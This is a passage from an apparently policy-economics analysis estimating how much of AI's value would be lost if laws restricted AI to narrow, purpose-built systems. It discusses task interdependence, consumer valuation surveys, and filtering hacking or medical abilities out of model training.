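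Weak links reduce the short-run economic loss from a restriction because they shrink the total gain and, as with software releases, narrow the gap between a strong tool and a weaker one. A retention rate calculated from time saved on a single task may therefore be too low.

Judging by earlier automation, a rule that kept AI out of new tasks could become very costly over several decades. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87 per cent of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened, even with machines improving at their actual rate.

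But the machines in that history were mostly narrow, such as combine harvesters and welding robots, which each do one job. The 87 per cent figure is evidence for extending automation to many tasks, but it doesn't show whether one machine should do them all. A narrow-systems regime would slow the spread of automation to new tasks, especially small ones, but would not stop it. The 87 per cent estimate is also preliminary, and it relies on asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated in each period, a step that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

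Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study a stricter kind of dependence, in which the qualities of the tasks multiply. They conclude that adding up tasks one by one, as the formula for *F* does, gives misleading answers, because automating one task changes the benefit of automating the others.

Suppose a report requires research, calculation, drafting and checking, and an unaided worker does each with a quality of 0.8. If the report's quality is the product of these four values, it is 0.8⁴, or 0.41. A general assistant that raises every step to 0.9 brings it to 0.66. If the law leaves equally good tools for only two steps, the report's quality is 0.52. This retains 44 per cent of the gain, rather than the 50 per cent expected if the gains from each step were added.

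Gans and Goldfarb also identify an effect in the other direction. A worker who hands two steps to a machine has more time for the remaining two. If that raised their quality from 0.8 to 0.85, the report would reach 0.59 and the retention rate would be about 71 per cent. So it isn't clear in general whether *F* overstates or understates the loss when tasks depend on each other.

The order of the tasks also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) finds that the steps people give to AI tend to be next to each other, and that people use AI less in jobs where the suitable steps are scattered. Each handover takes effort because someone has to explain the work to the AI and check the result. A set of locked tools that covered every second step of a job could therefore lose much more than half the gain.

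### Consumers and future uses

Wages are a poor guide to what people gain outside work. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* describes surveys that try to measure this by asking Americans whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a given sum, such as $10 or $100. The researchers estimate the benefit to American consumers by multiplying the average amount people require by the number of users. Their estimate rose 58 per cent, from $116 billion in July 2025 to $183 billion in July 2026.

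Between July 2025 and March 2026, most of the growth came from people valuing the tools more. After that, it came from new users, while the average valuation fell slightly. The average is far above the median, so a small number of people account for much of the total. Some of them may value AI mainly for their jobs, in which case adding the $183 billion to wage gains would count some benefits twice.

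On this measure, a rule would cost about $18 billion for every tenth of consumer value it eliminated. The surveys can't show how much it would eliminate, because they cover giving up every AI tool, not exchanging a general assistant for a set of narrow ones. Researchers could easily ask about that exchange, and the answers would come closest to a retention rate for consumers. The rate would probably be lower than for most jobs, because a person who asks about a rash, a tenancy agreement and a birthday speech in one evening is even less likely than a manager to buy three products.

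Future uses are even harder to value. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare generative AI with three earlier inventions. The light bulb raised productivity until everyone had one, and then the growth stopped. The electric dynamo had a longer effect because it kept improving and led to other inventions, such as new factory layouts. The microscope made research itself more productive. Baily and colleagues find that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope.

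*F* counts only the savings on work that people already do. If Baily and colleagues are right, much of AI's eventual value will come from products and ways of working that don't exist yet, which no retention rate can account for. This is probably the best economic argument against a strict rule, since inventors would have to guess in advance which tasks were worth building a system for.

Still, economists call a technology "general-purpose" if it has uses throughout the economy, and it doesn't have to consist of general-purpose machines. Most electric motors sit inside a single device, such as a fan or a drill. Baily and colleagues also cite earlier research on whether machine learning was already such a technology before ChatGPT. The benefits of generative AI have also been slow to arrive. In a McKinsey survey they mention, more than 80 per cent of the firms using it saw no tangible effect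 on company-wide earnings.

Conversable Economist suggests that AI-based medical research might contribute more to human well-being than faster growth would. A few extra years of healthy life wouldn't show up in *F*. It is unclear how much of that research could rely on narrow systems like AlphaFold, and this may be the most important question for estimating the full loss.

### Whether a general model can be narrowed cheaply

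The domain-locked rates in the example depend on someone continuing to train the underlying general models. Today a support product shares the cost of that training with chatbots, coding tools and thousands of other uses. If the law shut down open-ended assistants, the locked products would have to pay for all of it, and developers might charge more or train new models less often. The retention rate of 1.0 for customer support is therefore a safer assumption for the model a company already rents than for later models.

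One way around this would be to narrow the model itself, so that a product contained only the abilities it needed. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a general model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2026, provides evidence on how well this works. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model and didn't want to spread new hacking abilities, so it removed material on cyberattacks from the training.

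*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains how Moonshot measured the effect. The company noticed that the model was getting better at exploiting software flaws as training continued, and traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the model's practice tasks. It removed both but kept ordinary coding tasks. It then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, with the source code and a short hint, and allowed it three attempts to take control of the software.

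The released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded on 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained with the material left in. The previous model, Kimi K3, succeeded on 33.3 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Removing the material therefore prevented only about a sixth of the improvement. The model presumably got most of the rest from learning to program well.

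K3.1 Pro can still code well. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7 per cent on a test of coding agents, just below Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4 per cent. But the comparison with and without the cuts covers only hacking, so it doesn't show whether ordinary coding suffered. Moonshot's goal was also much easier than making a model that can't hack. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company as wanting to avoid extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

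Filtering works better when it starts earlier and the unwanted subject is easier to separate from the rest. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from models' initial training data. Their largest models would then need 7,000 times as much computation to reach a given level in medicine. Removing individual words and word fragments worked better than removing whole documents because it did less damage to the abilities they wanted to keep. K3.1 Pro, by contrast, was built on Kimi K3, which had already finished its initial training.

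Both projects removed one subject from a model that remained general. Making a narrow system is a different problem because it requires removing nearly everything except one subject. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) investigated this problem in two stages in *On the creation of narrow AI*.

They first tested whether a narrow model can learn its one task from the start, using an artificial puzzle in which a small neural network had to say whether the number of ones at certain places in a string of digits was odd or even. A hard version combined four easier ones. Of the 40 networks that also trained on the easy versions, 27 learned the hard one. None of the 40 trained only on the hard version learned it, even with far more examples of it than the successful networks had typically needed.

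So a narrow skill sometimes requires broad training because the network has to learn simpler skills first. Michaud and colleagues warn that the puzzle is contrived and that real tasks may behave differently. Self-driving cars, for instance, don't need to learn from a library of text. But the result may explain why good writing tools have all come from general models.

In the second stage, Michaud and colleagues removed parts of Llama 3.2 1B, a small general model from Meta, and then trained what was left on Python programs. This took less data than training a small Python model from scratch or training one to imitate a larger general model. Surprisingly, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least relevant to Python. Knowledge of Python was evidently spread across the model, which makes it hard to cut out everything else cleanly. The researchers didn't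 test whether the trimmed language models had lost their other abilities, which is what a regulator would care about most.

Narrowing a general model therefore seems to cost the company that sells the product little, but someone has to build the general model first. A law that permitted only purpose-trained systems would forbid that step, unless it let licensed developers train general models in secret and release only the trimmed versions. With that exception, and if trimmed models worked as well as domain-locked ones in support and programming, *F* under the strict rule would fall from 73 to about 59 per cent in the illustrative example. Most of the remaining loss would be in writing and consulting, where people are paying partly for breadth.

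### Whether the loss would be small

Anthony Aguirre is the most prominent defender of the view that restriction would forfeit little of AI's value. *Close the Gates* (Aguirre 2024) argues that humanity can have nearly all the benefits it really wants from AI without systems much more capable than the best then available. The Keep The Future Human website adds that people have barely begun to use the systems they have, and that some of the best AI, such as speech recognition and scientific prediction, is already narrow. Aguirre admits that cures for diseases would take longer to find and calls this "a real cost".

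This claim is about a ceiling on general models, so the illustrative values of *F* neither support nor contradict it, and the early productivity trials hardly test it. Training GPT-4, the model used in the consulting experiment, took about a fiftieth of the computation that Aguirre's example limit would allow. The limit would therefore have preserved all of the gain found in that experiment, and a trial of GPT-4 can't show what people would lose by never having much stronger models.

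The newer evidence is thin, but it suggests that stronger models add something. In METR's pilot, people with Claude Fable 5 needed about half as long to match what others did with Claude Opus 4.6. Historians solved old ciphers in 2026 that earlier models had failed to solve, and mathematicians used general models to prove famous conjectures. Capping AI capabilities at their 2024 level would probably have ruled out most of this. Little of it has been worth much money so far, which fits Aguirre's claim, but that claim is about everything humanity wants in the long run.

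Aguirre also argues that waiting is better than rushing because the benefits will still be there once people can build such systems safely. If so, much of the loss is only a delay. That argument is reasonable for office software but much less comforting for someone with a disease that a stronger system might have helped cure ten years sooner. However, the same person would also be exposed to whatever went wrong if developers rushed.

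Economists who expect slow growth give Aguirre some indirect support. Jones expects weak links to delay the large gains, so a few years of restriction might forfeit little output. Jones also argues that weak links may bring the dangers forward, because an attacker needs to break only one of them, for example by using AI to hack the financial system. *F* does not include harms of this kind. Aghion and Bunel's higher forecast and Baily and colleagues' comparison with the dynamo count against Aguirre's view. None of these economists set out to estimate what a restriction would cost, however. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers to the assumption of weak links.

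Critics of *A Narrow Path* are closer to Aguirre than they may seem. The blogger starship006 calls ControlAI's safety conditions "fairly costly", but gives no figure and seems as worried about their unpopularity as about lost output. The blogger objects mainly to one condition, the ban on AIs that improve other AIs, and finds most of the others reasonable. He or she would prefer a plan with a moderate "safety tax", meaning a smaller sacrifice of money or performance for safety.

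How much growth that one condition would forfeit depends on how much AI speeds up research. In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, this cycle raises economic growth to only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and interrupting part of it would forfeit little for a long time. If the whole economy instead starts to automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, and a ban on AI in research could forfeit most of the gain. ControlAI proposed the condition to prevent that sort of uncontrolled acceleration, so critics would count as a loss the same acceleration that supporters consider dangerous.
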